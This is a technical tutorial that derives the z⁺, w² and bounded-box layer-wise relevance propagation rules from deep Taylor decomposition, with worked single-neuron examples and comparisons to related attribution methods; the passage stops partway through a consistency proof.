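# Deriving the z-plus, w-squared and bounded-box relevance rules from the range of allowed inputs

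## How a Taylor expansion divides one neuron's output among its inputs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of methods for explaining a neural network's output for a particular input. Suppose a network turns a photograph into a score for the class "cat". An LRP method gives each pixel a *relevance*, the share of the score that the method assigns to that pixel, so that the relevances add up to the score. Plotted as an image, the relevances form a heatmap, which people use to check whether the score came from the cat or from the sofa behind it.

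The calculation starts at the output and works backwards through the layers. At each neuron, a formula called a *propagation rule* divides the neuron's relevance among its inputs. Most of those inputs are also neurons, so the division repeats until it reaches the pixels. There are many possible rules, and the relevance each pixel receives depends on which one is used.

Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) derives relevance rules by treating each neuron as a function of its inputs. It finds a nearby input at which that function is zero, then uses a Taylor expansion around that point to divide the neuron's output among its inputs. The range of allowed inputs determines which nearby points are eligible, so DTD gives a separate rule for each range: the w² rule for unrestricted real numbers, the z⁺ rule for nonnegative numbers, and the z^B rule for pixel values between fixed bounds. All three are special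 cases of one formula, which can be derived for a single neuron using basic algebra.

A neuron multiplies each input x_i by a weight w_ij, adds up the products, adds a constant b_j called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. Here that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive number as it is and turns a negative one into zero:

x_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j)

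The index j names the neuron and i runs over its inputs. The sum inside the brackets is the pre-activation. A neuron is active if its pre-activation is positive; otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

Suppose a neuron has inputs (0.1, 0.9, 0.4), weights (2, 1, −1) and bias −0.1. Multiplying each input by its weight gives 0.2, 0.9 and −0.4, which sum to 0.7, and adding the bias gives an output of 0.6. We could use the three products as the inputs' shares of the output, but because they sum to 0.7, we would also need a rule for handling the bias. We also have to decide whether the third input, which lowered the output, should get a negative share or zero.

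### Why LRP's rules needed a derivation

LRP did not originally settle such questions. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it as a set of constraints: total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next, and whatever relevance a neuron collects from above, it passes on in full to its inputs. They were explicit that different algorithms with different results can satisfy these constraints. Their own first example of a rule gives each input a portion in proportion to its product x_i w_ij:

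R_ij = (x_i w_ij / Σ_i′ x_i′ w_i′j) · R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of neuron j, R_ij is the portion assigned to input i, and i′ runs over the same inputs as i. The formula is undefined when the denominator is zero, as Bach and colleagues noted, so people used variants. The ε-rule adds a small stabilizing number to the denominator. The αβ-rule handles positive and negative products separately, weights them by α and −β, and requires α − β = 1.

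Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) report in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* that people typically choose ε and α to give heatmaps "the desired quality", and that the best values depend on the network. With α = 2 and β = 1, they got good heatmaps on CaffeNet, an image classifier. The same setting tended to give heatmaps that were too sparse on GoogleNet, a deeper network, and large amounts of negative relevance on the MNIST handwritten digits.

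This is an unreliable way to choose an explanation. People who already knew which pixels the network relied on would not need the heatmap, and for people who don't know, "desired quality" can easily come to mean "matches what the viewer expected". Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, call the evaluation of such explanations inherently circular for roughly this reason. Deriving the explanation from something more basic would avoid this circularity.

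Montavon and four colleagues, all of whom had also worked on the LRP paper, describe the earlier choice of rules as "mainly heuristic" in the DTD paper and offer DTD as the missing theory. *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (2023) still describes LRP's rules as typically heuristic and DTD's as derived from Taylor expansions.

### What a good division should satisfy

Montavon and colleagues set down three definitions for a function f that is never negative, such as the output of a ReLU network:

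- A division of f(x) into relevances is *conservative* if, for every input x, the relevances sum to f(x).
- It is *positive* if no relevance is ever below zero.
- It is *consistent* if it is both conservative and positive.

Consistency implies that when the network outputs zero, every relevance is also zero, so the relevances cannot be large positive and negative values that cancel.

These conditions are weak. Montavon and colleagues point out that spreading the output evenly over all pixels, or giving all of it to the first pixel, would satisfy the definition of consistency. They use the definitions to check rules derived in other ways.

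Requiring positive relevances is also a contentious modelling choice, and a rule that violates it is not necessarily wrong. Bach and colleagues considered a rule that divides the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. On the neuron above, it would return (0.08, 0.36, 0.16), which is conservative and positive. They found the rule unrealistic for many classification problems because it gives every input the same sign as the output, even an input that counted against it. In their scheme, negative relevance marks evidence against the class. Montavon and colleagues, writing in the same year, explicitly assume that the model contains no contradictory evidence.

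### Expanding around a root point

A first-order Taylor expansion describes a function near a reference point x̃ by its value there plus its slope in each direction:

f(x) = f(x̃) + Σ_i (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i) + ε

Each term of the sum involves only one input's displacement, so it is natural to call that term the input's relevance. The residual ε collects the higher-order terms, most of which mix several inputs, so it isn't obvious how to divide them among the inputs. The value f(x̃) can't be attributed to any input.

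DTD expands at a *root point*, where the function is zero, so the f(x̃) term vanishes. At other points, f(x̃) can contain most of the output, and that part is not assigned to any input. Expanding the example neuron at a point where it still outputs 0.5 would leave only 0.1 to divide among the inputs. Montavon and colleagues show that sensitivity analysis, the older practice of scoring inputs by their squared derivatives, amounts to an expansion at a point infinitesimally close to x. Almost all of the output is then in f(x̃) and is not assigned to any input.

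Expanding the whole network at once is difficult because a good root is hard to find. Searching for the nearest root is an optimization problem that may be non-convex and takes a lot of computation for a large network. Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues add in *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition*, the journal version of the DTD paper, that the nearest root in large networks is often an image that people can't tell apart from the original. The expansion builds its explanation from the difference x − x̃, so a difference that no one can see explains very little. DTD therefore expands one neuron at a time, where finding a root means solving one linear equation.

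The setting for the derivation is a network with a single layer of ReLU neurons, all feeding one output that adds them up:

x_k = Σ_j x_j, with x_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j) and b_j ≤ 0 for every j

The output neuron starts with relevance R_k = x_k, and the first step is to divide that among the neurons x_j. The sum is already linear with slope 1 in each x_j, so all that remains is to pick a root. Many combinations of numbers sum to zero, but the x_j come out of ReLUs and cannot be negative, and the only nonnegative numbers that sum to zero are all zeros. With that root, neuron j gets 1 · (x_j − 0), or simply

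R_j = x_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j)

In this step, the *input domain*, the set of values the inputs may take, ruled out every root except one, and the rest of DTD builds on this idea. A root inside the domain is called *admissible*. The equation also gives R_j as an explicit function of the inputs x_i, which a second expansion needs. In networks with more layers, a neuron's relevance also depends on the layers above it, so this expression holds only approximately.

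### The general direction formula

Now expand R_j itself. If the neuron is off, x is already a root, R_j is zero, and there is nothing to divide. If it is active, start at x and walk in a straight line until the pre-activation falls to zero. Let v be the *search direction*, with one component v_i per input, and let t measure how far to go:

x̃ = x − t·v

(Montavon and colleagues write x + t·v, which only flips the sign of t.) The direction may differ from neuron to neuron. At the root the pre-activation is zero, so

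Σ_i (x_i − t·v_i) w_ij + b_j = 0

The terms without t add up to the pre-activation at x, which equals R_j because the neuron is active. That leaves R_j − t · Σ_i v_i w_ij = 0, and so

t = R_j / Σ_i v_i w_ij

On the active side the neuron is a linear function plus a constant, and its slope with respect to input i is w_ij everywhere. The relevance of input i is that slope times the displacement, w_ij · (x_i − x̃_i) = w_ij · t · v_i. Inserting t gives

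R_ij = (v_i w_ij / Σ_i′ v_i′ w_i′j) · R_j

An input usually feeds several neurons, and its total relevance is the sum of what it gets from each:

R_i = Σ_j (v_i w_ij / Σ_i′ v_i′ w_i′j) · R_j

The expansion is exact because a straight line has no higher-order terms. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) make the same point about the root search in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*. To get a particular rule, we only need to specify v.

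The fractions in front of R_j share a denominator equal to the sum of their numerators, so they sum to one and conserve relevance for any v that is not perpendicular to the weights. Summed over all neurons, the inputs' relevances equal Σ_j R_j, which is the network's output. If v is perpendicular to the weights, Σ_i v_i w_ij = 0. This happens for the example neuron when v = (1, −2, 0). The first input falls, the second rises twice as fast, and their effects cancel. The pre-activation therefore stays constant along the line, which runs parallel to the boundary between active and off and never meets it.

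Conservation holds even when v is a poor choice. Take v = (1, 0, 0), which moves only the first input. Then t = 0.6/2 = 0.3, the root is (−0.2, 0.9, 0.4), and the relevances are (0.6, 0, 0). They sum to 0.6, as they must, but the first input receives all the relevance even though the second contributed far more to the output.

Positivity does restrict v. Multiplying v by any nonzero number leaves the fractions unchanged, so one can always orient v so that Σ_i v_i w_ij is positive, which makes t positive too. With that orientation, no input gets negative relevance exactly when

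v_i w_ij ≥ 0 for every i

On the way to the root, every input must either stay where it is or move in the direction that lowers the neuron's pre-activation. Inputs with positive weights may only decrease, and inputs with negative weights may only increase. Any input that moves the other way raises the pre-activation and gets negative relevance.

### Checking that the root is admissible

The root (−0.2, 0.9, 0.4) has a second defect if the inputs come from other ReLU neurons, because no ReLU can output −0.2. The expansion would then explain the neuron by comparing it with a state that cannot occur. To avoid this, Montavon and colleagues choose a line or segment that starts at x, verify that it stays inside the input domain and contains a root, and put its direction into the general formula.

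When the domain has edges, the convenient way to do this is to choose an endpoint e and set v = x − e. The walk is then at x when t = 0 and at e when t = 1. Two things need checking:

1. The segment from x to e lies inside the input domain.
2. The neuron is off at e.

If both hold, the root is admissible. The pre-activation is positive at x and zero or negative at e, and it changes at a constant rate in between, so it equals zero at exactly one point on the segment. In the formula t = R_j / Σ_i v_i w_ij, the denominator is the pre-activation at x minus the pre-activation at e. The pre-activation at x is R_j and the pre-activation at e is at most zero, so the denominator is at least R_j. Since R_j is positive for an active neuron, the denominator cannot be zero, and t is greater than 0 and at most 1.

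The first condition holds whenever e is a legal input, because the real vectors, the nonnegative vectors and the vectors inside a box each form a convex set. In a convex set, a segment with both ends in the set stays in the set.

Setting the first input of the example neuron to zero and leaving the others unchanged gives an endpoint that fails, e = (0, 0.9, 0.4). These activations are allowed, but the pre-activation there is 0.9 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.4, so the neuron is still active and the segment ends before it reaches the root. Reaching the root requires lowering the first input further, to −0.2, which gives the inadmissible root above.

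The test guarantees only an admissible root, which need not be the nearest admissible one. In *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, a short workshop summary of the method, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016) concede that a fixed direction of this kind is "not necessarily optimal". They use it because finding the nearest root under constraints would mean solving an optimization problem for each neuron.

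### The simplest endpoint: walking to the origin

The most obvious endpoint is the origin, with every input at zero. Then v = x − 0 = x, and the general formula turns into

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij / Σ_i′ x_i′ w_i′j) · R_j

This is the *z-rule*, named after the shorthand z_ij = x_i w_ij. Bach and colleagues had already given this formula as their first example of an LRP rule, which they found by matching relevance to the signals that pass forward through the network. In DTD, the same formula comes from shrinking all inputs toward zero in equal proportion until the neuron switches off.

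Does it pass the test? The origin is a real vector, it is nonnegative, and it lies in any box whose bounds satisfy l_i ≤ 0 ≤ h_i, so the segment stays inside all three domains. At the origin the pre-activation is just b_j. The requirement b_j ≤ 0 therefore makes sure that the neuron is off there. For the example neuron t = 0.6/0.7 = 6/7, and the root is one seventh of the original input:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
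|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value x_i | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | |
| Weight w_ij | 2 | 1 | −1 | |
| Product x_i w_ij | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.7 |
| Root point x̃_i = x_i/7 | 0.014 | 0.129 | 0.057 | |
| Relevance R_ij | 0.171 | 0.771 | −0.343 | 0.6 |

(The rounded relevances add up to 0.599.) Each relevance is the corresponding product scaled down by 6/7, so the z-rule spreads the bias's −0.1 over the inputs in proportion to what they contributed. In general the factor is R_j / (R_j − b_j). With a zero bias the factor is 1, and each input gets exactly x_i w_ij, its value times the neuron's slope. When b_j ≤ 0, the factor never exceeds 1, so no input's relevance from this neuron can be larger in size than x_i w_ij. The division by zero that worried Bach and colleagues also cannot happen at an active neuron with b_j ≤ 0.

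The relevances are conservative but not all positive. The third input has a negative weight, so lowering it from 0.4 to 0.057 while moving toward the origin raises the pre-activation. The product v_3 w_3j = 0.4 · (−1) is negative, and so is the input's relevance, −0.343. An admissible root therefore does not guarantee positive relevances. This result may well be acceptable to someone who reads negative relevance as counter-evidence, but consistency requires an endpoint at which the third input does not decrease.

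Whether the segment from the origin to x contains a root depends on the sign of the bias. If the bias is +0.1 instead of −0.1, the neuron outputs 0.8 at x and 0.1 at the origin, so there is no root between them. The formula still gives t = 0.8/0.7 = 8/7, which overshoots the origin and lands at −x/7, where all three inputs are negative. The relevances still sum to 0.8, so the total doesn't reveal the problem. Partly to stay close to the theory, Montavon, Samek and Müller advise people who plan to use LRP to constrain biases to be zero or negative during training.

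### Is the origin a valid root point?

Sixt and Landgraf object to this use of the bias. The DTD paper justifies b_j ≤ 0 on the grounds that it guarantees a root point at the origin. Sixt and Landgraf give the example of a network whose biases are all −1. It outputs zero at the origin and everywhere around it, so the gradient there is zero. An expansion at the origin would give every input zero relevance, however large the output at x. A Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is only reliable within one *linear region*, a connected set of inputs on which the gradient is constant, and the origin lies in a different linear region from any x at which the neuron is active.

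This is right about the origin, as the example neuron shows. Expanding there does not give an acceptable division of its output, 0.6. The neuron's bias is −0.1, so it is inactive at and near the origin, and the true gradient there gives relevances of (0, 0, 0). Using the slopes from the active side instead gives (0.2, 0.9, −0.4), which sum to 0.7 and so exceed the output by 0.1, the size of the bias.

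But the derivation of the z-rule expands at x/7, where the segment crosses the boundary of the active region, not at the origin. The origin is only the segment's endpoint e. It is an allowed input at which the neuron is off, so the segment must cross the boundary somewhere. The crossing and the origin coincide only when the bias is zero, and then the objection does not arise because the origin lies on the boundary.

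The ReLU has a kink at the crossing, where the slopes are (2, 1, −1) on the side of x and zero on the other. DTD uses the slopes from the side of x. One could call this a convention, but the whole path from x to the crossing lies on that side, so it is hard to see what other slopes one would use. Montavon and colleagues avoid the kink in their 2016 summary by placing the root point in the neuron's "active set", the inputs with positive output, where the output is near zero. If the root point is just short of the boundary, where the example neuron still outputs 0.001, the gradient is unambiguous and the inputs share 0.599. This total approaches 0.6 as the root point approaches the boundary. Sixt and Landgraf themselves put the root on the boundary and take the gradient from the active side when they retrace the one-layer derivation. For a single neuron, then, their objection applies to a careless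 sentence in the DTD paper but does not affect the formula.

The objection has more force against another part of that sentence, where Montavon and colleagues write that a root at the origin ensures the applicability of *standard* Taylor decomposition, meaning one expansion of the whole network around one point. For example, suppose a network with a single input x adds the outputs of two neurons, max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 2). At x = 3 the neurons output 2 and 1, so the network outputs 3. The nearest root of the network is x = 1. Just above that point only the first neuron is active, so the slope is 1, and the expansion accounts for 1 · (3 − 1) = 2. The missing 1 is the second neuron's output, because that neuron is off at every root of the network and contributes nothing to the slope there. If each neuron is expanded around its own root, at 1 and at 2, the total is 2 + 1 = 3.

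Montavon and colleagues found the same loss in an experiment. They trained a one-layer network with 400 hidden neurons and nonpositive biases to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor digit from 4 to 9, then compared the network's output with the sum of the pixel relevances. The single expansion at the nearest root lost a large fraction of the output. As an approximate root, they used the nearest point where the output had dropped below a tenth of its original value, but this approximation accounts for a loss of less than a tenth of the original output. With a separate root for each neuron, the relevances summed to the output, as the algebra requires.

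## Unbounded real inputs and the w² rule

When an input can be any real number, every root is allowed, so the domain alone does not determine which one to use. Montavon and colleagues choose the root closest to x in Euclidean distance. They reason that a good reference point removes whatever the neuron detected and otherwise stays as close to the original input as possible.

### Finding the nearest root

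The roots of an active neuron are all the points where its pre-activation is zero or negative. The closest one must lie on the boundary, where the pre-activation is exactly zero, because a segment from x to any point beyond the boundary has to cross it first. The task is therefore to minimize

½ Σ_i (x̃_i − x_i)² subject to Σ_i x̃_i w_ij + b_j = 0

The ½ only simplifies the derivative. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds λ times the constraint to the function and sets the derivative with respect to each x̃_i to zero:

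(x̃_i − x_i) + λ w_ij = 0, and so x̃_i = x_i − λ w_ij

This is the line x − t·v with v_i = w_ij and t = λ, so the search direction is the weight vector. The squared distance is convex and the constraint is linear, which means that this solution is the minimum and that no other point ties with it. Putting v = w into the general formula gives t = R_j / Σ_i w_ij² and

R_i = Σ_j (w_ij² / Σ_i′ w_i′j²) · R_j

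This is the *w² rule*. For the example neuron the squared weights sum to 6, so t = 0.6/6 = 0.1:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value x_i | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | |
| Weight w_ij | 2 | 1 | −1 | |
| Squared weight | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Root point x̃_i | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | |
| Relevance R_ij | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The root is about 0.24 from x, while the z-rule's root at x/7 is 0.85 away. The third input has a negative weight and rises from 0.4 to 0.5 on the way to the root, so its relevance is positive, whereas under the z-rule it was −0.343.

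The first coordinate of the root is −0.1, which is allowed if the inputs can be any real numbers. If the inputs came from an earlier ReLU layer, the root would be inadmissible, but the formula would still return the same relevances.

### Consistency and the bias

The relevances are positive because R_j is never negative and each share is a square divided by a sum of squares. They are also conservative, as they are for any search direction not perpendicular to the weights.

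The weight vector is perpendicular to itself only if every weight is zero, which makes the shares 0/0. The neuron's pre-activation is then b_j. Since b_j ≤ 0 in the one-layer network, the neuron outputs zero and has no relevance to pass on. The rule can therefore skip this neuron, which completes the proof.

The proof uses the sign of the bias only when all the weights are zero. If at least one weight is nonzero, the pre-activation falls at a constant rate along the line x − t·w, so the line reaches the boundary whatever the bias is. With a bias of +0.1, the example neuron outputs 0.8, the root is about (−0.17, 0.77, 0.53), and the relevances are about (0.53, 0.13, 0.13). The expansion is as exact as before. A neuron with a positive bias whose weights are all zero has the same output for every input, so it has no root, and it would make little sense to credit its output to any input.

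### Shares that do not depend on the input

The fraction w_ij² / Σ_i′ w_i′j² does not contain x. In their supplement, Montavon and colleagues treat this as convenient because a program can square and normalize the weight matrix once and reuse it for every heatmap. Ignoring x is also the rule's main weakness. If the example neuron receives (0, 0.9, 0.2) instead, its output is still 0.6 and the relevances are still (0.4, 0.1, 0.1), so the first input gets two thirds of the relevance even though its value is zero.

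Whether that is absurd depends on what zero means. On a scale where zero is just a value in the middle, such as degrees Celsius, comparing an input of 0 with one of −0.2 is as reasonable as any other comparison. If zero means that a feature is absent, the rule assigns most of the relevance to an absent feature.

For a single neuron, the w² heatmaps of any two images differ only in overall strength. With several neurons, they can also differ in shape, because the heatmap adds up each neuron's fixed pattern of normalized squared weights in proportion to its relevance R_j for that input. Montavon and colleagues note that this weighting makes the explanation individual. The fixed patterns may be why their w² heatmaps of handwritten digits were blurred and not quite aligned with the digits.

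In their 2016 summary, Montavon and colleagues describe the rule as sensitivity times saliency, where saliency is the neuron's activation. The squared derivative of an active neuron with respect to input i is w_ij², so sensitivity analysis gives the example inputs scores of (4, 1, 1) wherever the neuron is active. The w² rule multiplies these squared slopes by the activation and divides by their sum, so the resulting relevances add up to the neuron's output.

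### Garson's measure

Montavon and colleagues also mention a resemblance to an older measure of variable importance, which Garson published in 1991 for networks with one hidden layer. As R Documentation's *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm* explains, the method traces all the connections from an input through the hidden layer to the output, tallies their weights and scales the result relative to the other inputs. Before that final scaling, the formula printed in *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, a paper that applies the measure to biomass processing, amounts to

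Σ_j (|w_ij| / Σ_i′ |w_i′j|) · |u_j|

where u_j is the weight from hidden neuron j to the output. There are two differences from the w² rule. Garson uses absolute weights where the w² rule has squares, so the example neuron's shares would be (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) instead of (0.67, 0.17, 0.17). And the fixed number |u_j| stands where the w² rule has R_j, so Garson's measure gives one ranking for the whole network, whatever the input.

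A rule with absolute weights can also be derived by measuring distance differently. If the distance between two points is the largest change in any single input, the nearest root is reached by changing every input by the same amount, in the direction that lowers the pre-activation. The general formula then gives the shares |w_ij| / Σ_i′ |w_i′j|. If the distance is the sum of the changes, the nearest root is reached by changing only the input with the largest weight, and the example neuron's relevances are (0.6, 0, 0). The domain is the same for these two distances as for Euclidean distance, so the squares in the w² rule come from the choice of Euclidean distance.

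In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) tested Garson's measure and other methods on simulated data in which they had set the importance of each variable. Garson's measure performed worst. The best method multiplied the raw, signed weights along each path and added up the products. Its rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones, against 0.28 to 0.74 for the others. A likely reason, given in the package documentation on CRAN, the archive for R software, is that Garson's measure takes absolute values, so contributions with opposite signs cannot cancel as they do in the network.

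Olden and colleagues did not test the w² rule, but squaring the weights also removes their signs. Take a network that adds max(0, x_1 + x_2) and max(0, −x_1 + x_2). At the input (1, 3), the two neurons output 4 and 2. Their total of 6 equals 2·x_2, so small changes to x_1 have no effect. The w² rule still splits each neuron's output evenly between the inputs and assigns them relevances of (3, 3), while the z-rule assigns (0, 6).

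### Changing the units changes the shares

Euclidean distance treats a change of 1 in any input as equally large, so it depends on the units. Converting the example neuron's first input from centimetres to millimetres changes its value from 0.1 to 1, so its weight has to change from 2 to 0.2 to keep the neuron's output the same. In general, multiplying an input by s divides its weight by s and its squared weight by s².

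The neuron computes the same function as before, but the squared weights are now 0.04, 1 and 1. The relevances change from (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) to about (0.01, 0.29, 0.29), so the most relevant input becomes the least relevant. The z-rule does not have this problem, because the product x_i w_ij stays the same.

This hardly matters for images, because pixels normally share one scale, but it matters a great deal for tabular data, where one column may hold ages in years and the next incomes in dollars. Recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its weight by a thousand and its squared weight by a million. Unless the columns are first put on comparable scales, the relevance that the w² rule assigns to them partly reflects the choice of units.

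The usual remedy is to standardize by dividing each column by its standard deviation σ_i. The weight of the rescaled column is σ_i w_ij, so the shares become proportional to σ_i² w_ij², which no longer depends on the original unit. Standardizing is still a choice of distance, in which typical changes in different columns count equally. Folding the standardization into the first layer's weights makes the shares depend on the units again, even though every prediction stays the same. Standardizing also doesn't help with yes/no columns, where a root at 0.7 is not a possible record, so the premise that every real vector is allowed fails.

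### Signal and noise

In *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks*, Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) propose choosing the search direction based on how the data were generated rather than on the input domain.

In their model, the input is a signal plus a distractor plus random noise. The signal is a·s, where s is the quantity the neuron should detect and the vector a, called the *pattern*, gives how much each input changes when s changes. The distractor is structured variation unrelated to s. To recover s, the weights must satisfy Σ_i w_i a_i = 1 and cancel the distractor. Cancelling the distractor can turn the weight vector far from the direction of the pattern.

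The same researchers and three co-authors, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, have a two-input example. The first input is s + d and the second is d alone, where d is a random distractor. The weights (1, −1) recover s perfectly, although the second input by itself contains no information about it. With s = 0.6 and d = 0.3 the input is (0.9, 0.3), and each rule makes a different guess about which part of it is distractor:

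| Search direction | Root point | Relevances |
|---|---|---|
| Input itself (z-rule) | (0, 0) | (0.9, −0.3) |
| Weights (w² rule) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.3) |
| Pattern (1, 0) | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.6, 0) |

The explanation leaves out the part of the input that remains at the root. The true distractor is (0.3, 0.3), and only the pattern direction leads to it. Using the z-rule means assuming that the data contain no distractor. Using the nearest root means assuming that the signal lies along the weight vector, with a = w / Σ_i w_i². The second assumption holds when the distractor is orthogonal to the signal, but it fails here.

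The error can be large. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich et al., 2023) derives the optimal weights for a similar problem, in which only the first of two features carries information about the class. If the features' noise has standard deviations s_1 and s_2 and correlation c, the weights are in the ratio 1 to −c·s_1/s_2. With c = 0.8 and s_1 twice s_2, this ratio is 1 to −1.6, and the w² rule would give the uninformative feature 2.56/3.56, or 72 percent, of the relevance. Measuring that feature in different units could push its share close to 0 or 100 percent.

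The figure of 72 percent is wrong under Wilming and colleagues' definition, under which a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target. But the model does use the second feature, and somebody who wants to know what would happen if that sensor broke needs to know that. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) offers the best reason for caring about the statistical definition: people use explanations to decide what to change in the world, and changing a variable like this one alters the model's output without altering the outcome that the model predicts. The w² shares don't serve either purpose very well, because they give the second input of the small example positive relevance although raising it lowers the output.

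### Learning the direction from data

In the 2016 paper, Kindermans and colleagues suggest a small change to the w² rule so that it can be used in every layer. They set the search direction to zero for any input whose value is zero and leave the other weights as they are. They call this the w⁺-rule, but the plus refers to active inputs, not to the positive part of a weight. At the input (0, 0.9, 0.2), the example neuron's relevances become (0, 0.3, 0.3), so the zero input no longer receives any relevance. But at the original input (0.1, 0.9, 0.4), no value is zero, so the variant coincides with the w² rule and the root's first coordinate is still −0.1. The variant therefore doesn't guarantee an admissible root after a ReLU layer.

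They also tried learning the direction by regressing each input on the neuron's pre-activation. They ran what they describe as a preliminary test on noisy MNIST digits, using a network with 200 hidden neurons. The z-rule's heatmaps were crisp without noise and got worse as the noise increased, while both new rules were much less affected. But the active-input variant assigned positive relevance to the entire image, and the learned-direction rule often assigned more relevance to the black area beside a digit than to the digit.

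*PatternAttribution*, from the 2017 paper, develops the learned direction. In its linear form, Kindermans and colleagues estimate the pattern as a_i = cov(x_i, y) / var(y), where y is the neuron's pre-activation, and use v = a in the DTD formula. In the two-input example this gives the correct direction, (1, 0). Because y is a weighted sum of the inputs, the vector of covariances equals the inputs' covariance matrix times w. If the inputs are uncorrelated, its components are σ_i² w_i, the same direction that standardizing produced. If they are correlated, it points in the direction of the nearest root under the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the correlations. The linear method therefore still takes a nearest root, but it measures distance using the data's covariance, so the result no longer depends on the inputs' units.

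For ReLU neurons, they prefer a version that estimates the pattern from the examples on which the neuron is active. The ReLU outputs zero on the other examples, so the weights only have to cancel distractors when the neuron is active.

Neither version guarantees positive relevances. If the signal appears in two inputs with strengths 2 and 1 and the same distractor is added to both, the right weights are again (1, −1), and the relevances are 2s and −s. They sum to s, but the second is negative whenever the neuron is active. PatternAttribution also requires training data to estimate the patterns, which took three to four hours on four graphics processors for VGG-16, an image classifier.

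The evidence from VGG-16 is mixed for the w² rule. Kindermans and colleagues tested how well a linear regression could predict a neuron's output from what remained at the root, which ideally contains none of the signal. With the weight vector as the direction, moving to the root removed some of this information in the first layer but hardly more than a random direction did in the higher layers. The learned directions did far better in every layer, but this is less impressive because they were optimized for the same measure, though on different images. Since Montavon and colleagues intended the w² rule for the input layer, the results are stronger evidence against the proposal to use it in every layer.

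A second test covered up image patches in order of relevance and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. The ReLU version of PatternAttribution did best by a large margin. The linear version did worse than the w² direction, and both did slightly worse than the z-rule, so learning the direction from data does not guarantee a better heatmap. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) reports that PatternAttribution has shown weaknesses on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark in which uninformative variables interact with the signal in nonlinear ways.

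## Nonnegative activations and the z⁺ rule

Beyond the first layer, a neuron's inputs usually come from other ReLU neurons, so they are never negative, even if they are added or averaged on the way. The input domain is then the set of vectors with no negative components.

The w² root often lies outside this domain, as it does for the example neuron, because an input with a positive weight becomes negative whenever t·w_ij exceeds x_i. This always happens when x_i is zero. ReLU layers typically output many zeros, and a single zero input with a positive weight is enough to put the w² root outside the domain.

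DTD therefore replaces the nearest root with one found along a fixed search direction, chosen so that it always reaches an admissible root.

### Shrinking only the exciting inputs

Call an input *exciting* if its weight is positive and *inhibiting* if its weight is negative. DTD keeps the inhibiting inputs fixed and shrinks the exciting ones toward zero in equal proportion. The endpoint e therefore has e_i = 0 for exciting inputs and e_i = x_i for inhibiting ones, and the search direction v = x − e is

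v_i = x_i if w_ij > 0, and v_i = 0 otherwise

(An input with zero weight gets no relevance whether it moves or not.) The endpoint has to pass the two checks for an admissible root:

1. Every component of e is either zero or equal to x_i, so e is nonnegative. The domain is convex, so the whole segment from x to e is nonnegative too.
2. The pre-activation at e is Σ_i x_i w_ij⁻ + b_j. Each product multiplies a nonnegative input by a weight of at most zero, and b_j ≤ 0, so the neuron is off.

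With this direction, v_i w_ij equals x_i w_ij⁺ for every input, and the general formula becomes the *z⁺ rule*:

R_i = Σ_j (x_i w_ij⁺ / Σ_i′ x_i′ w_i′j⁺) · R_j

For the example neuron, the denominator is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1, so t = 0.6/1.1 = 0.545:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value x_i | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | |
| Weight w_ij | 2 | 1 | −1 | |
| Product x_i w_ij⁺ | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.1 |
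| Endpoint e_i | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | |
| Root point x̃_i | 0.045 | 0.409 | 0.4 | |
| Relevance R_ij | 0.109 | 0.491 | 0 | 0.6 |

All three coordinates of the root are allowed activations. The root is 0.49 from x, about twice as far as the w² root, and some other allowed roots are closer to x.

Montavon, Samek and Müller remark in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* that this segment "incidentally guarantees" both an admissible root and positive relevances. Moving an exciting input toward zero both keeps it in the domain and lowers the pre-activation, which positivity requires. Leaving the third input at 0.4 avoids the negative relevance it got under the z-rule.

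The rule also takes little computation. Montavon, Samek and Müller copy the layer, set its negative weights and its biases to zero, and run the inputs forward through the copy to get the denominators. They then divide each R_j by its denominator, pass the results backward through the copy and multiply by the inputs x_i. Standard neural network libraries provide both passes, including for convolutional layers.

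### Why the rule is consistent

In the first of the proof's two cases, the denominator Σ_i x_i w_ij⁺ is positive. The rule then conserves relevance, like every other instance of the general formula, and every portion is nonnegative because the fractions and R_j are nonnegative.

If the denominator is zero, every x_i w_ij⁺ is zero, so no input contributes positively. The pre-activation is then at most b_j. Since b_j is at most zero, the neuron outputs zero and has no relevance to pass on.

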